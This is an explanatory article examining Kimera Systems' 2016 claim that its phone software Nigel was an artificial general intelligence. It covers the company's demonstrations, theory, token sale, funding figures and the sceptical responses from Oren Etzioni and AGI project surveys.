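# Skeptical reception of Mounir Shita's claim that Nigel was an artificial general intelligence

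## What Kimera Systems claimed about Nigel

Nigel is software for phones and other connected devices that Kimera Systems, a small company in Portland, Oregon, announced in August 2016. Mounir Shita, the company's founder and chief executive, called it an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most experts then thought was years or decades away. The public record of the claim is limited to company releases, a few news items, an entry in two surveys of AGI projects, and the doubts of one named researcher, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Nearly all the information about what Nigel could do comes from Kimera or from people promoting the company's later sale of cryptocurrency tokens.

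AGI usually means AI that can learn and reason across a wide range of domains. Many people also require human-level ability. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, for example, defines it as AI that matches or beats people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Narrow AI is built or trained for one task or a limited set of tasks. GeekWire's news report on the launch, *KImera's Nigel is born*, illustrated the difference by saying that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo could beat human masters at the board game Go but could not order a pizza, while Apple's phone assistant Siri might manage the pizza but was not much good at Go.

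Neither program could apply what it had learned to the other's domain. Using what was learned in one domain to do better in another is called transfer learning. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* notes that transfer learning often comes up in discussions of AGI for this reason. Kimera based its pitch on it, claiming that Nigel could apply whatever it learned in one setting to any other.

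### Shita and the road to the launch

Shita came to AGI from business. *User:NickGilman/sandbox*, an unpublished Wikipedia draft, describes him as a Norwegian serial entrepreneur born in Oslo in 1976. The account name matches that of Nicholas Gilman, Kimera's chief sales officer, so the draft is best treated as a company source. nwinnovation's *Kimera Systems Launches AI Software* (2016), a notice in the regional technology press, lists Cybility, GoLife Mobile and PayWi among Shita's earlier companies. PayWi handled mobile payments, and Kimera's profile on the fundraising site Gust, *Kimera Systems, Inc*, lists Burger King and the coffee chain Dutch Bros. among the businesses that used it.

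Shita dates the AGI research to 2005, when he began asking what intelligence is and looked to physics, not the brain, for an answer. According to a roadmap in *KIMERA*, a promotional post from the time of the token sale, an "early non-AGI incarnation" went on the market under the GoLife Mobile name in 2007, a first AGI prototype worked in 2010, and Kimera Systems incorporated in Oregon in 2012. The founding date is January 2012 in the Gust profile but June in the Wikipedia draft. The software is named in honour of Nigel Deighton, a wireless expert and former research vice president at the analyst firm Gartner, who died in 2013. The company counted him among the technology's principal architects.

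On 27 July 2016 Kimera Systems announced that it had closed a round of angel funding (early money from private investors) and that Nigel was about to be "born". The birth took place at a party in downtown Portland, where Shita switched the program on for a closed beta, a trial of unfinished software by invited users only. *A bot is born* (Alan, 2016), posted on 9 August, dates the party to "Friday", which makes it 5 August.

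The number of people who took part in the trials is unclear. According to the roadmap, the first beta had about 20 people in Portland. Kimera Systems (2017) described the original testers as coming from the United States, Europe, Africa and Asia when it announced in June 2017 that the beta was open to all Android devices. By 2018 the company reported over a thousand participants across two betas. These accounts are compatible if the trial began with a small Portland group and most people joined later, but the company did not break down the thousand by date or place, or indicate how long anyone used the software.

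A phone app followed. *Nigel AGI* (2017), a listing on the product-launch site Product Hunt, gives the app's launch date as 17 October 2017 and describes it as "a knowledge-based AI assistant for your phone". The token sale took place in 2018.

### How the wording changed

Kimera used the term AGI throughout, but what it said Nigel had achieved varied from one announcement to the next:

- In July 2016, before the launch, Kimera called itself the developer of "the world's first commercial human-like intelligence technology for connected devices". insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel* carried almost the same phrase in August.
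- In September 2016 Nigel had become "commercially deployable", in the announcement that ran as insideHPC's *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense Via Observation* (2016). The occasion was a first test in which beta users took their phones to the cinema. Guess, writing for the site Dataversity, quoted the company's view that reaching this milestone on smartphones was "a strong indication" that Nigel could be deployed and scaled up. The beta was still closed.
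- In June 2017 Nigel was "capable of human-like problem solving" and worked "without any domain restrictions", but it was also "still at the baby stage".
- In April 2018 Kimera was "the world's first company to develop a working model of AGI", in the words of Kimera Systems' *Kimera Develops Artificial General Intelligence Decades Ahead of Industry Expectations* (2018).

Kimera's claims about Nigel varied in strength, with no steady trend. The undated Gust profile, which describes the product as still in development, already calls Nigel the "world's first strong artificial intelligence engine". Both the most sweeping claim and the most guarded one appear in the white paper that set out Kimera's plan for buyers in its token sale, which a cryptocurrency blog reposted in *KIMERA has produced a series of videos* (2018). In it, Kimera claims to have invented "the first ever artificial general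 intelligence" and to have demonstrated "a fully functional AGI solution back in 2010", but also warns that "the existence of AGI cannot be proven without substantial further development".

That warning appears among legal notices about risk, which companies write as cautiously as they can, so it is weak evidence that anyone at Kimera privately doubted the claim. But Kimera did concede there that nobody had yet established the claim.

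The descriptions of Nigel as fully functional in 2010 and as a baby in 2017 are compatible on a generous reading. Kimera held that nobody can design an AGI to solve a particular problem and that people must instead raise one, much as they raise a child. The learning machinery might then have been complete in 2010 while the system had learned very little. Shita's most careful public statement, quoted in 33rd Square's *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology* (2017), fits this reading. He argued that deep learning, the pattern-recognition technique behind most recent AI, was unlikely to lead to AGI, added "I'm open to being wrong", and said only that Kimera's own approach was "showing evidence of general learning" and of "early comprehension".

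Kimera's repeated claim that Nigel arrived decades before most experts expected is harder to defend. The forecasts GeekWire cited were for human-level AGI, so a baby-stage system does not beat them.

### A general learner or a human-level one

Kimera's claim that Nigel was an AGI could mean two things. In the weak sense, an AGI can learn in any domain and carry its learning across domains, however little it knows so far. In the strong sense, it must also perform at about the level of a person. Kimera's product descriptions from 2017 fit the weak sense. Its white paper defines AGI in the strong sense, as "machines thinking at, or beyond, human cognitive levels", though Shita's letter in the same document refers to the "capacity" for human-level reasoning, which a baby might be said to have.

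Each claim needs different evidence. For the weak claim, the program must improve, but the level it reaches hardly matters. The Wikipedia draft gives the example of an ordinary chess program, which cannot apply its knowledge to poker or to industrial controls, whereas an AGI could. To check this, a tester would teach one copy of the program chess, then teach poker to that copy and to a fresh one, and see whether the first learned faster. A program could pass this test even if it played both games badly. Its code would have to stay the same throughout, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the games, since a developer who knows the second task in advance can build help for it into the first. The tester would also need to repeat this with many unrelated pairs of tasks, because "any domain" is a very broad claim.

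The strong claim requires human-level performance across many tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Excelling at one task, as AlphaGo does, is little evidence for it, and the claim is false if the system cannot learn even one everyday mental task that most adults can do. Kimera's own account shows that Nigel did not meet this standard in June 2017. The company still expected Nigel to learn, over the following twelve months, to read and write "at an elementary school level" and to develop a general understanding of cause and effect, social cues and common sense.

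The weak claim is much harder to refute because any failure can be put down to immaturity. The usual remedy is for the developer to say in advance what a system of a given age should be able to do. Kimera's twelve-month expectations were a step towards this, although "a general understanding of cause and effect" would need a much more precise definition before anyone could score it. Reading and writing would have been easy to check, but Kimera mentioned neither in its April 2018 release, ten months into the twelve.

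Supporters also seem to have regarded the existing software as a beginning. *Kimera Systems*, a sympathetic post from July 2018, calls the tests "just the first steps" and says a human-like AGI would need trillions of pieces of sensor data from millions of devices. Kimera had far fewer users than this would require, and it planned to attract the rest with its token.

### Money and the token sale

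Kimera was tiny by the standards of the field. Its Gust profile lists six employees, and the 2018 promotional post with the roadmap names about a dozen staff besides advisers and consultants. The company did not say how much it raised in July 2016, and the available figures differ:

| Source | Figure |
|---|---|
| Regulatory filing, as reported by nwinnovation | about $250,000 for the 2016 round |
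| Roadmap in the promotional post | about $500,000 in seed funding, closed in the second quarter of 2016 |
| Craft, a company database | $528,500 in total |
| I amsterdam's startup listing | $70,000 seed plus $460,000 angel |

The first figure comes from nwinnovation's *Kimera Systems Gets Funding For Artificial Intelligence Software* and is the only one based, even indirectly, on an official document. It may be consistent with the others, since a company can file before it has received all the money. The figures in Craft's *Kimera Systems* and I amsterdam's *Kimera Systems* agree closely with each other and roughly with the roadmap, but all three may come from the company. I amsterdam's entry also describes a business that rents out AI photo booths, so it has probably mixed up two firms. Around half a million dollars before the token sale is a reasonable estimate, but only an estimate.

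Kimera sought far more from its token sale, an initial coin offering (ICO), in which a company raises money by selling new cryptocurrency to the public. *Kimera AGI* (2018), a summary by a writer who disclosed having bought tokens, gives a minimum target of $25 million and a maximum of $250 million, with one billion tokens on offer at 0.00036 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network) each. Kimera justified these targets by pointing to other AGI companies. White-paper text reposted in *Kimera* cites Google's purchase of DeepMind for about $550 million and places Kimera "in the same bracket". The comparison depends entirely on the AGI label, because Kimera had no record of results or revenue comparable to DeepMind's.

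The tokens were to serve as money inside a network built around Nigel. People would earn them by letting apps on their phones pass sensor data to the system. Device makers, app developers and operators of network nodes would also earn a share, and Kimera would take a small fee on transactions. Holders could spend tokens on premium features or discounted goods. According to the roadmap post, 62% of the money raised would go to operations and development and 22% to acquisitions, mainly of existing apps whose users would supply Nigel with data.

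Kimera was frank about some of the risks in its white paper. It treated the tokens as securities under US law, told buyers that they had "no intrinsic worth", and said their value depended on Nigel's performance and the company's public image. The paper was muddled on other points. One passage denies token holders any voting rights in running the company, while another promises that they can elect two of its seven directors.

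The sale was to proceed in stages. A private round in early 2018 sold out within 24 hours, according to the token buyer's summary. *KIMERA*, another promotional post, puts that round at only 7.9 million tokens, less than 1% of the billion on offer and worth about 2,800 ether at the list price. A pre-sale for buyers outside the United States, with a 100% bonus, was due to run from 14 May to 15 July 2018. The main public sale needed approval from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and still had no date in the second week of July. No reliable account establishes that the public sale took place or how much the pre-sale raised. Craft lists the company as "Closed", without a date or a reason. Its funding total does not appear to include proceeds from a large token sale, though such databases often omit token sales.

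Shita, Kimera's founder, has continued to work on AGI. System Malfunction's interview *AI Critic* introduces Shita as the head of EraNova Global, a "physics-first" programme on the nature of intelligence, and as a critic of the idea that large language models amount to AGI. Shita gave a talk on the same theme in Portland in December 2025, and AI Tinkerers' *Science of Intelligence* (2025) describes the speaker as a "Physicist".

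## Demonstrations and technical documents that outsiders could examine

Kimera described four things that Nigel did on people's phones before mid-2017, and later gave token buyers an outline of the theory and architecture behind them. All four accounts come from the company. 33rd Square and insideHPC largely reproduced its press releases. GeekWire wrote its own report, but relied on Kimera's account of the one demonstration it covered.

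| Demonstration | Data Nigel reportedly had | What it reportedly did | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered menu | Location, food preferences, restaurant menus | Showed a person outside a restaurant only the dishes that suited them | 2014 or 2015 |
| Meeting reply | A text message, plus attendees' locations and calendars | Answered "is everyone there?" with "everyone is here except you" | Before August 2016 |
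| Cinema | Location and phone settings | Silenced phones as people entered a cinema | 2016 |
| Babysitter's call | Location, calls taken and rejected, the spouse's presence | Silenced every call at dinner except the babysitter's | Between August 2016 and June 2017 |

Kimera gave no number of trials, error count or log for any of these, and no comparison with a simpler program.

### The four demonstrations

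For the meeting reply, Kimera put Nigel on the phones of everyone due to attend. One person was running late and texted a colleague to ask whether everyone was there. The colleague had silenced their phone and missed the message, so Nigel answered it. The software had to recognise the question, find the meeting in the calendar, check which of the invited phones were at the venue and send back the result.

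A programmer could write each of those steps by hand, so the demonstration is interesting only if Nigel learned them. Kimera implied that it had when it said in 2017 that everything Nigel did resulted from unsupervised observation. But the company never described what Nigel had observed. Presumably it would have needed to observe people asking and answering similar questions, along with their calendars and locations. Logs of those exchanges, or Nigel's replies to variations such as "who's missing?" or "have you started?", would show whether Nigel had learned the steps.

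The reported date of this test also changed. GeekWire calls it "an early internal test", and the launch release, which insideHPC carried in August 2016, also places it in early testing. In June 2017, Kimera Systems listed the same exchange as a milestone of the closed beta, which began only at the launch. Kimera may have repeated the test with beta users, but the reply is the same in both versions, so the company more likely reused the earlier example. Calling the exchange a beta milestone makes it sound like something that happened to an ordinary user, but the participants in an internal test may well have been staff who knew what the software was supposed to do.

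According to the launch release, each person's data stayed in a "personal cloud" closed to Kimera and to other people's clouds. Yet Nigel needed several people's locations to answer the latecomer. The participants could have agreed to share them, but Kimera did not explain how the sharing worked.

The filtered menu is the oldest of the four. Kimera ran this test at Super Mobility Week, a wireless trade show in Las Vegas. The first such show took place in September 2014, according to TSNN's *CTIA Super Mobility Week Launches to Success in Las Vegas* (2014). The 2016 show was due to open a month after the launch release (Harris, *CTIA Super Mobility 2016 Will Be Held September 7 9*, 2016), so the test dates from 2014 or 2015. That fits the July 2016 funding announcement, in which Kimera said it had been demonstrating Nigel for more than a year.

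According to the launch release, Nigel learned whether a person had "a particular kind of food preference or sensitivity" and filtered the menu accordingly. A phone has no sensor for what its owner eats, and the 2014 show lasted three days, a short time in which to infer an allergy from behaviour. Visitors may have typed their preferences in. The 2017 version of the restaurant feature, which suggested one or two places for lunch, took account of health and fitness goals "the user may have set". Filtering a menu by preferences a person has entered is an ordinary database search, so the source of the preferences matters more than the number of trials.

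Kimera promoted the cinema test most heavily. It told its beta users to go to the movies with Nigel on their phones, and according to the 2017 release, the software needed only three days to learn that people silence their phones there. According to the original announcement, which insideHPC reprinted, Nigel also dimmed the screens. Kimera called the exercise "a fully unsupervised learning test", but in the same sentence said it had given the testers "some guidance".

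Whether those two statements conflict depends on what "unsupervised" means. In machine learning it usually means learning from data without labelled answers, and sending people to a cinema does not label any data. But in 2017 Kimera defined it much more strictly, as "free from any human intervention whatsoever". The cinema test fails that standard because Kimera chose the activity and the type of place. If Kimera also reminded people to silence their phones, it supplied the behaviour that Nigel was supposed to discover. *Kimera Systems*, the supporter's post from July 2018, says that the testers were asked to do what they normally do, which would not have supplied that behaviour, but it gives no source.

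Nigel also had to identify which buildings were cinemas. Kimera said Nigel could "observe that a movie theater is a type of location", but digital maps already label places by type, so Nigel may just have looked this up. If it did, it could have gone from silencing phones in Portland to silencing them in "any movie theater, anywhere in the world" by using the map's labels, without generalising by itself.

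The token-sale roadmap's figure of about 20 testers in Portland could not have shown that Nigel worked in cinemas around the world, though the users on four continents mentioned in the 2017 release might have. According to the supporter's post, the worldwide silencing happened in "a later test", which would reconcile the two accounts, but nobody gave the number of cinemas, countries or visits.

Even a successful worldwide test would not have shown transfer learning, the ability on which Kimera based its case for AGI. Going from one cinema to another stays within a single domain, though going from cinemas to libraries, funerals or lectures would be a modest form of transfer. One version of the roadmap, in *What is Kimera* (2018), lists "First 'transfer learning' detected" next to a second beta with 1,000 people in the second quarter of 2017. The copies in *KIMERA* and another post of the same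 name omit this entry. None of these versions specifies what Nigel transferred, or between which domains.

The babysitter example comes from a single user. At a restaurant with his wife, he rejected every call except one from the babysitter, and the next time the couple went out for dinner, Nigel did the same for him. Kimera said that Nigel had "started to learn the concept of 'a date'". A much simpler explanation is that Nigel copied what he had done the last time. A different babysitter would be a good test, because someone who understands why parents answer the babysitter would let the new number through too. The number of errors is especially important here because a program that forms a habit after one evening will also pick up many accidental ones, and a company can easily find one success among them to put in a press release.

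A few outsiders saw Nigel at work. In the July 2016 announcement, Ben Larson of Pacific Alpine Investment Group, one of Kimera's new investors, called Nigel's capabilities "mind-blowing" after an in-depth look and conversations with several AI experts. He named neither the experts nor the tasks Nigel had performed. From June 2017, anyone with an Android phone could apply to join the beta, but no tester is known to have published a systematic evaluation.

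### A simple rule that would do the same

Suppose a hypothetical program works only by counting. For each type of place on a digital map, it records how many visits people made and on how many of them they silenced their phones. Once it has 20 visits to a type of place, it checks whether people silenced their phones on at least 80% of them. If so, it silences the phone of any user who enters a place of that type.

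Suppose 20 testers each go to a cinema once and 17 silence their phones. That is 85%, so the rule takes effect. When the next user enters a cinema, whether in Portland or Oslo, their phone goes silent automatically.

This program reproduces nearly everything Kimera reported. It learns within days, from behaviour alone, and applies what it learns worldwide. It also fits Kimera's statement that Nigel did not contain "any code focusing on specific use-cases", because the word "cinema" appears only on the map. The same code would learn to silence phones in libraries if enough people visited them.

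On those 20 visits, the rule would also have silenced three phones whose owners had left the sound on. And 20 visits are too few to establish a habit with much confidence. If only 70% of all cinema-goers silenced their phones, about 11% of samples of 20 would still include 17 or more who did. It would therefore have been useful for Kimera to publish a record of unwanted silencing.

The cinema result provides hardly any evidence for general intelligence, because a program that worked by counting could have behaved the same way. Nigel may still have done something far more sophisticated.

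A better test would give Nigel and the counting rule the same data and compare them on situations absent from that data. An outside tester could write down 30 such situations in advance, with the right action for each, and Kimera would then freeze its software. Some might involve new settings, such as a courtroom or a funeral. Others might be exceptions within a familiar setting, such as a cinema employee who has to answer the phone at work. The counting rule would do nothing in the courtroom, because it would have no visits to count, and would wrongly silence the employee's phone. If Nigel got many more of the 30 right, it would have learned something about why people silence their phones. If it did no better than the rule, there would be no reason to credit it with more than counting.

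Phone software can work out what its user is doing and offer help without being an AGI. Kenneth Nitz's staff page at SRI, a research institute, lists two patents on "inferring a mobile user's current context and proactively providing assistance". That phrase fairly describes all four of Kimera's demonstrations, and neither patent's title includes the term "general intelligence".

### Intelligence as a change in spacetime

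Kimera answered such objections by saying that Nigel rested on a general theory. The fullest account of the theory is in NickGilman's unpublished Wikipedia draft, which quotes the white paper. Shita assumed that more intelligent creatures are better at achieving a variety of goals, then asked what achieving a goal involves physically. Moving a cup to the far end of a table, for example, moves a collection of particles. Shita argued that every goal requires particles to move, and concluded that intelligence is "the process of changing the composition of spacetime".

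Taken literally, this definition of intelligence is far too broad. It would include a river that carries a cup downstream, since the river also moves particles. A person moving a cup wants it somewhere and chooses a movement that gets it there, but the definition leaves out both the desire and the choice. Shita's argument depends mostly on his opening assumption about goals, which one can accept without any physics. Kimera also spoke of a "quantum mechanics approach", but the cup example doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, and the surviving extracts contain no equations.

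Shita later improved on this. According to System Malfunction, the theory he now promotes models a goal as "a physically realizable future state". This brings goals back in and excludes impossible ones, but it still gives a programmer no method for finding the actions that lead to the goal.

Kimera's account of the algorithm is similarly general. *What is Kimera* describes a single algorithm that learns cause and effect by observing the world through people's devices. It stores what it learns in "subnets", uses these to build models of space, time and effects, and works out what needs to change for people to reach their goals. To program this, an engineer would need to know what a subnet contains, how a new observation changes it, how the algorithm distinguishes a cause from a coincidence, and how it chooses between possible actions. The extracts cover none of this.

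The third gap is the most serious, because the company's supporters presented learning cause and effect as what set Nigel apart. The examples in the promotional posts are all simple associations. The roadmap post *KIMERA* gives the cinema rule as "Cause: Go into Cinema. Effect: Mute phone", which is almost exactly the counting rule. In *KIMERA*, a post about the architecture, a user regularly turns off the bedroom light and then silences the phone, and Nigel learns that the first action causes the second. But the user does both because they are going to bed, so turning off the light is not the cause.

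A tester could check which of the two Nigel had learned by turning off the light while the user was getting dressed to go out. A program that had learned only the association would silence the phone anyway. The supporter's post compares Kimera's method to the work of Judea Pearl, a prominent researcher on causation, but Pearl's work depends on this distinction between seeing two things happen together and changing one to see what happens to the other.

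Kimera also did not derive a testable prediction from the theory, such as how many observations Nigel would need to learn a given habit, or which of two systems would learn faster. *What is Kimera* came closest, stating that the 20 billion devices then online were enough "to begin raising AGI from infancy", while a mature AGI would need far more. It did not explain the basis for this claim or say what Nigel should be able to do with a given number of devices.

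Kimera's descriptions of the technology also do not quite match. In 2016 the company said that Nigel learned through "an ever-growing neural network", but in 2017 Shita said that the approach did not use deep learning. Both statements can be true, since a neural network need not be deep, and Kimera may have meant only a network of connected devices. A technical paper would have clarified this.

### The three layers

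The architecture is easier to follow. Kimera divided the system into three parts, which *KIMERA*, a post that appears to copy the white paper, sets out in some detail:

- **Device:** Software on the phone collects sensor data and carries out Nigel's decisions. Kimera planned to start with apps, and hoped that manufacturers would later build it into the operating system.
- **Personal agent:** A separate program holds each person's data under that person's control. Kimera would host these agents at first, and encouraged people to move them elsewhere.
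- **AGI node:** The core algorithm runs here and does the learning. Anyone from a large telephone company to a coffee shop could operate a node.

When a user entered a cinema, the phone would send its location and settings to the agent. A node would use such data to learn that people silence their phones in cinemas, and would later switch phones to silent there. The nodes would share what they learned through a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly) and accept a piece of knowledge once more than half of them agreed on it. This was meant to stop a government or company, including Kimera, from teaching Nigel falsehoods.

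Learning by majority agreement has obvious weaknesses. Agreement shows that a belief is common, not that it is true, and the method handles local customs badly. If people silence their phones in cinemas in most countries but not in one, the majority would impose its habit there. The protection against manipulation would also have been weak at first, because Kimera planned to host the first nodes itself. The same post that promises control "by humanity" also offers node operators the "ability to bias the intelligence" on their own networks.

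Kimera's growth plans were inconsistent too. It hoped for tens of thousands of nodes within two to three years, but its roadmap had only 1,000 by the first half of 2020.

The architecture is plausible enough as a design for a data network. It specifies where software runs and who holds the data, but the claim to general intelligence depends entirely on the algorithm in the third layer. The counting rule would fit into this architecture, with the phone reporting each visit, the agent storing it and the node counting the visits.

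### Publication, code and patents

The April 2018 white paper is the most detailed technical document that Kimera is known to have released. The promotional posts link to two different versions of the file. Much of what is known about its technical content comes from passages copied into those posts and the Wikipedia draft, so a detail missing from the copies may have been in the original.

No peer-reviewed paper, public code or benchmark score for Nigel is known. In its roadmap, Kimera promised open-source code for the personal agent in the first half of 2019. Even if Kimera had delivered it, that code would not have settled whether Nigel was an AGI, because the learning algorithm was part of the AGI node, which Kimera planned to release as a product. Promotional posts mention a university's review of the algorithm but do not include its findings.

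Ordinary web searches have found no patent in Kimera's name. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a patent can be in an inventor's name and only a search of the patent offices' own databases could rule one out. A patent would matter because *What is Kimera* told token buyers that the company's intellectual property put "a theoretical floor" under the value of their tokens. Kimera may have meant trade secrets, which nobody outside the company could have valued.

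There are innocent explanations for all of this. Small companies often keep their methods secret, and their staff may not have time to publish. Kimera also expected the token sale to pay for much of the roadmap, so a missed deadline could as easily be due to a lack of money as to a fault in the technology. Bowles did not name Kimera in *Blockchain Isn’t Enough to Get Me Excited About AGI-ICOs*, but wrote that if the AGI companies selling tokens in 2018 failed, it might be hard to separate the faults of the technology from those of the financing.

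### The forecast that Nigel would learn to read

In June 2017 Kimera predicted that Nigel would read and write at an elementary-school level within a year. Schools have standard tests for this, so the company could have given Nigel one in June 2018 and published the score.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the achievements that Kimera announced in the same release. Nigel was supposedly choosing restaurants by "comprehending their respective menus", and had understood a text message well enough to answer it. A system that comprehends menus can already read, at least a little. More likely, Nigel matched words in menus to a list of preferences, and Kimera used "comprehend" loosely. That would also weaken the release's claim that the beta had shown early comprehension of reality.

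There is no known report that Nigel learned to read, or that it tried and failed. The supporter's post appeared in July 2018, 13 months after the forecast and during the token pre-sale, when news of a reading AGI would have been very useful to Kimera. The post does not mention reading or writing, and its main example is still the cinema test. The podcast notes for AI and You's *206* (2024) still described Nigel as a "prototype smartphone app that learned how to silence itself in a movie theater".

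## How journalists, researchers and supporters responded

Only one news report on Nigel appears to include a named outside expert's opinion. Science journalist Alan Boyle wrote it for GeekWire in August 2016, within days of the launch party. A photo caption called Kimera's use of the term AGI "a controversial claim". The report ended with two questions that the expert, Oren Etzioni, had sent by email: "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?"

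Etzioni's email may have been longer, but GeekWire printed only those ten words. No other named researcher seems to have criticised Nigel in public.

### What Etzioni's questions demand

A full answer to the first question would list Nigel's tasks, how often it succeeded at each, and what it could not do. Boyle had just described the meeting reply, so readers already had a small part of the answer. The word "actually" matters because Kimera tended to mix what Nigel had done with what it was supposed to do later. For example, Shita said in the launch release that Nigel "will understand" the latecomer's question, although Kimera described a test in which Nigel supposedly already had.

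Answering the second question requires a procedure that people outside Kimera could follow. They would need a definition of AGI, a test that Nigel could fail, and access to the software, which was still in closed beta. Kimera partly answered the first question over the next ten months, with the cinema test and the babysitter example. It never published an answer to the second, although outside testing became easier when the beta opened to Android owners in June 2017.

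Etzioni could have asked both questions even if he accepted that Nigel answered the text message and silenced phones. He also did not call Shita's claim false, at least in the words GeekWire quoted.

GeekWire attributed his scepticism to most experts' long timelines for human-level AGI. Kimera had cited similar forecasts as a measure of its breakthrough. These forecasts are a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but they cannot prove a particular claim wrong.

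Two passes on a hard enough test could change even a strong sceptic's mind, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone in 2016 thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company like Kimera had built an AGI. If an AGI would certainly pass the cinema test, but ordinary software would pass it 90% of the time, a pass would raise that chance only to about 1 in 900. If an AGI would certainly pass a harder test, but ordinary software would pass it only 1% of the time, one pass would raise the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 9%, and a second, independent pass would raise it to about 91%.

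### Other coverage

Another sceptical article, *What is Artificial General Intelligence? And has Kimera Systems made a breakthrough?*, called the claim "a tad ambitious, to say the least". It has surfaced only as an excerpt on a news aggregator, so its author and original outlet are uncertain. Without the author's name or reasons, the remark adds little to Etzioni's questions.

insideHPC, a trade site about high-performance computing, ran the launch release without any outside comment. Its readers learned that Kimera "has validated Nigel's ability to learn and react", but not how, or whether anyone outside the company had checked. Boyle was more careful and attributed most such statements to Kimera. Even so, he wrote in his own voice that Nigel "understood the context of the question" in the meeting test. Nigel's reply alone cannot establish that.

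Shita also had friendlier interviewers. The Tech Academy, a coding school, had him on its podcast and called the episode one of its most interesting. The show notes introduce Nigel with Kimera's own description, "the world's first human-like artificial intelligence technology". In the interview, Shita discussed the hype around AI and contrasted Kimera's "scientific approach", which starts from a theory of intelligence, with the more common engineering approach. This distinction was probably his best reply to people who found the demonstrations unimpressive, since a sound theory could matter more than an early product. But his argument then depends mostly on the theory, which Kimera had only outlined.

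The shortage of critics is weak evidence for or against Shita's claim. Researchers usually respond to papers, code or benchmark results, and Kimera had published none they could examine. It was also a very small company, so most researchers may never have heard of Nigel. Critical comments may also exist on forums such as Bitcointalk, where Kimera's token sale had its own thread.

### Nigel's place in two surveys of AGI projects

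The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, included Nigel in both of its surveys of AGI projects. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 active projects. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 72 and classified Nigel as follows:

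| Attribute | Nigel in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| Type of institution | Private corporation |
| Open-source code | No |
| Military connections | Unspecified |
| Lead country | United States |
| Partner countries | Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Norway, Russia |
| Stated goals | Humanitarian |
| Engagement on safety | Unspecified |
| Size | Small-medium |

Only the number of partner countries listed for Kimera had changed since 2017, rising from none to six. The survey defined partner countries broadly. It listed one for the Swiss company NNAISENSE because one of its founders lived in Texas. Kimera's six came from the "about us" page of its website, so they may only show where some of the small company's staff and advisers lived, rather than a large expansion.

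The surveyors listed Kimera's position on safety as "unspecified" because they found no public sign that it was working on AGI safety or supporting such work. They had a separate label for projects that dismissed the subject. Kimera's supporters did describe one relevant safeguard, the majority rule for its nodes.

The survey relied on public information throughout. Nigel's entry cites Kimera's website for nearly everything and Boyle's report for a comparison with Siri and Alexa. It attributes the main claims to the company, as in its statement that Kimera unveiled Nigel "claiming" it was the first commercially deployable AGI.

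To count as active in 2020, a project needed only one visible update from 2018 to 2020, and a blog post or a change to its website was enough. The update did not have to show technical progress, because the surveyors recognised that companies might do their research in private. A project that had publicly shut down in 2019 would still count. Kimera's 2018 announcements therefore met the time requirement, whatever the company did afterwards.

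Fitzgerald and colleagues also explained that their method was "not suited" to assessing whether a project could build AGI. That would depend on talent, money, computing power and management, which companies often do not disclose. It would also depend on whether the technical approach was viable, and experts disagreed about that. They used a project's size as a rough substitute and warned that it could be misleading.

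The institute wanted to know which countries, institutions and goals were involved in AGI research, so that policymakers could see whom any rules would need to cover. These choices made sense for that purpose, because leaving out a serious project would have been worse than including a weak one. The list also includes Intelligent Artifacts, another small American company that claimed to have built "a true AGI", so inclusion did not mean that the surveyors accepted such claims.

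Nigel's listing in the 2020 survey counts slightly in Kimera's favour. The survey has a separate appendix for projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little further activity, which does not include Nigel. The surveyors evidently thought Kimera was doing more than using the label, but they did not specify which activity persuaded them. The listing suggests only that Kimera was trying to build an AGI, not that it had succeeded.

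### Endorsements from an investor and a university

The strongest praise came from the investor Ben Larson. In a July 2016 announcement by Kimera Systems, he called Nigel's capabilities "mind-blowing" and said the implications of a technology able to learn "across every domain" were "astronomical". He said that after due diligence, the decision to invest was "an easy one".

Larson's investment suggests that his praise was sincere, though it also gave him a financial interest in others sharing his view. Investing can also make sense when a claim is probably false. If a company had a 1% chance of being sold for DeepMind's price of about $550 million, and would otherwise be worth nothing, it would be worth about $5.5 million before allowing for the wait. Buying shares at a lower valuation could therefore be sensible. Larson sounded far more confident than that, but he did not explain what the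 AI experts he consulted had told him, and their assessment would be much more useful than his investment.

Kimera mentioned other impressive supporters without naming them. In June 2017 it announced that "several of the world's leading tech giants, venture capitalists and AI research groups" were taking part in the beta. Joining a beta takes little commitment, and a company could claim that a tech giant had joined if one of the giant's employees installed the app out of curiosity. The token-sale roadmap in *KIMERA* also lists a 2015 nomination by the Telecom Council of Silicon Valley as the most disruptive startup. That would be a sign of commercial interest, but it came before the closed beta began.

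If Kimera Systems' account is accurate, the most important endorsement came from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), a university in New York State. In April 2018 Kimera announced that RIT had approached the company, supported its "quantum mechanics based approach" and would be the first university to bring AGI into its teaching and research. The announcement linked to a video of Kimera's visit to the university. The website of the newspaper Newsday also carried Kimera's press release, which had RIT's backing in the headline (Kimera, 2018).

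*KIMERA*, a promotional post written as part of a campaign that rewarded people for publicising the token sale, claims that RIT reviewed the theory, algorithm and technical structure. It acknowledges that AGI "sometimes receives so many doubtful views", and responds mainly by citing RIT's support.

According to the roadmap, RIT announced its plans in early 2018, but no statement from the university itself has been found. Kimera did not mention a review in its own announcement, and it dated the sharing of its infrastructure to the autumn of 2018. Any earlier review would have had to rely on documents, a demonstration or some earlier form of access. A design on paper would not have shown RIT whether Nigel could learn in unfamiliar domains.

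RIT may well have planned to work with Kimera. Universities often try out new software, and a lecturer can use a program in class without believing everything its maker claims. A statement from RIT would count as independent support only if it named the people who reviewed Nigel, described what they had access to and reported what they found. Results from the planned research would be stronger support, but none appear to be public.

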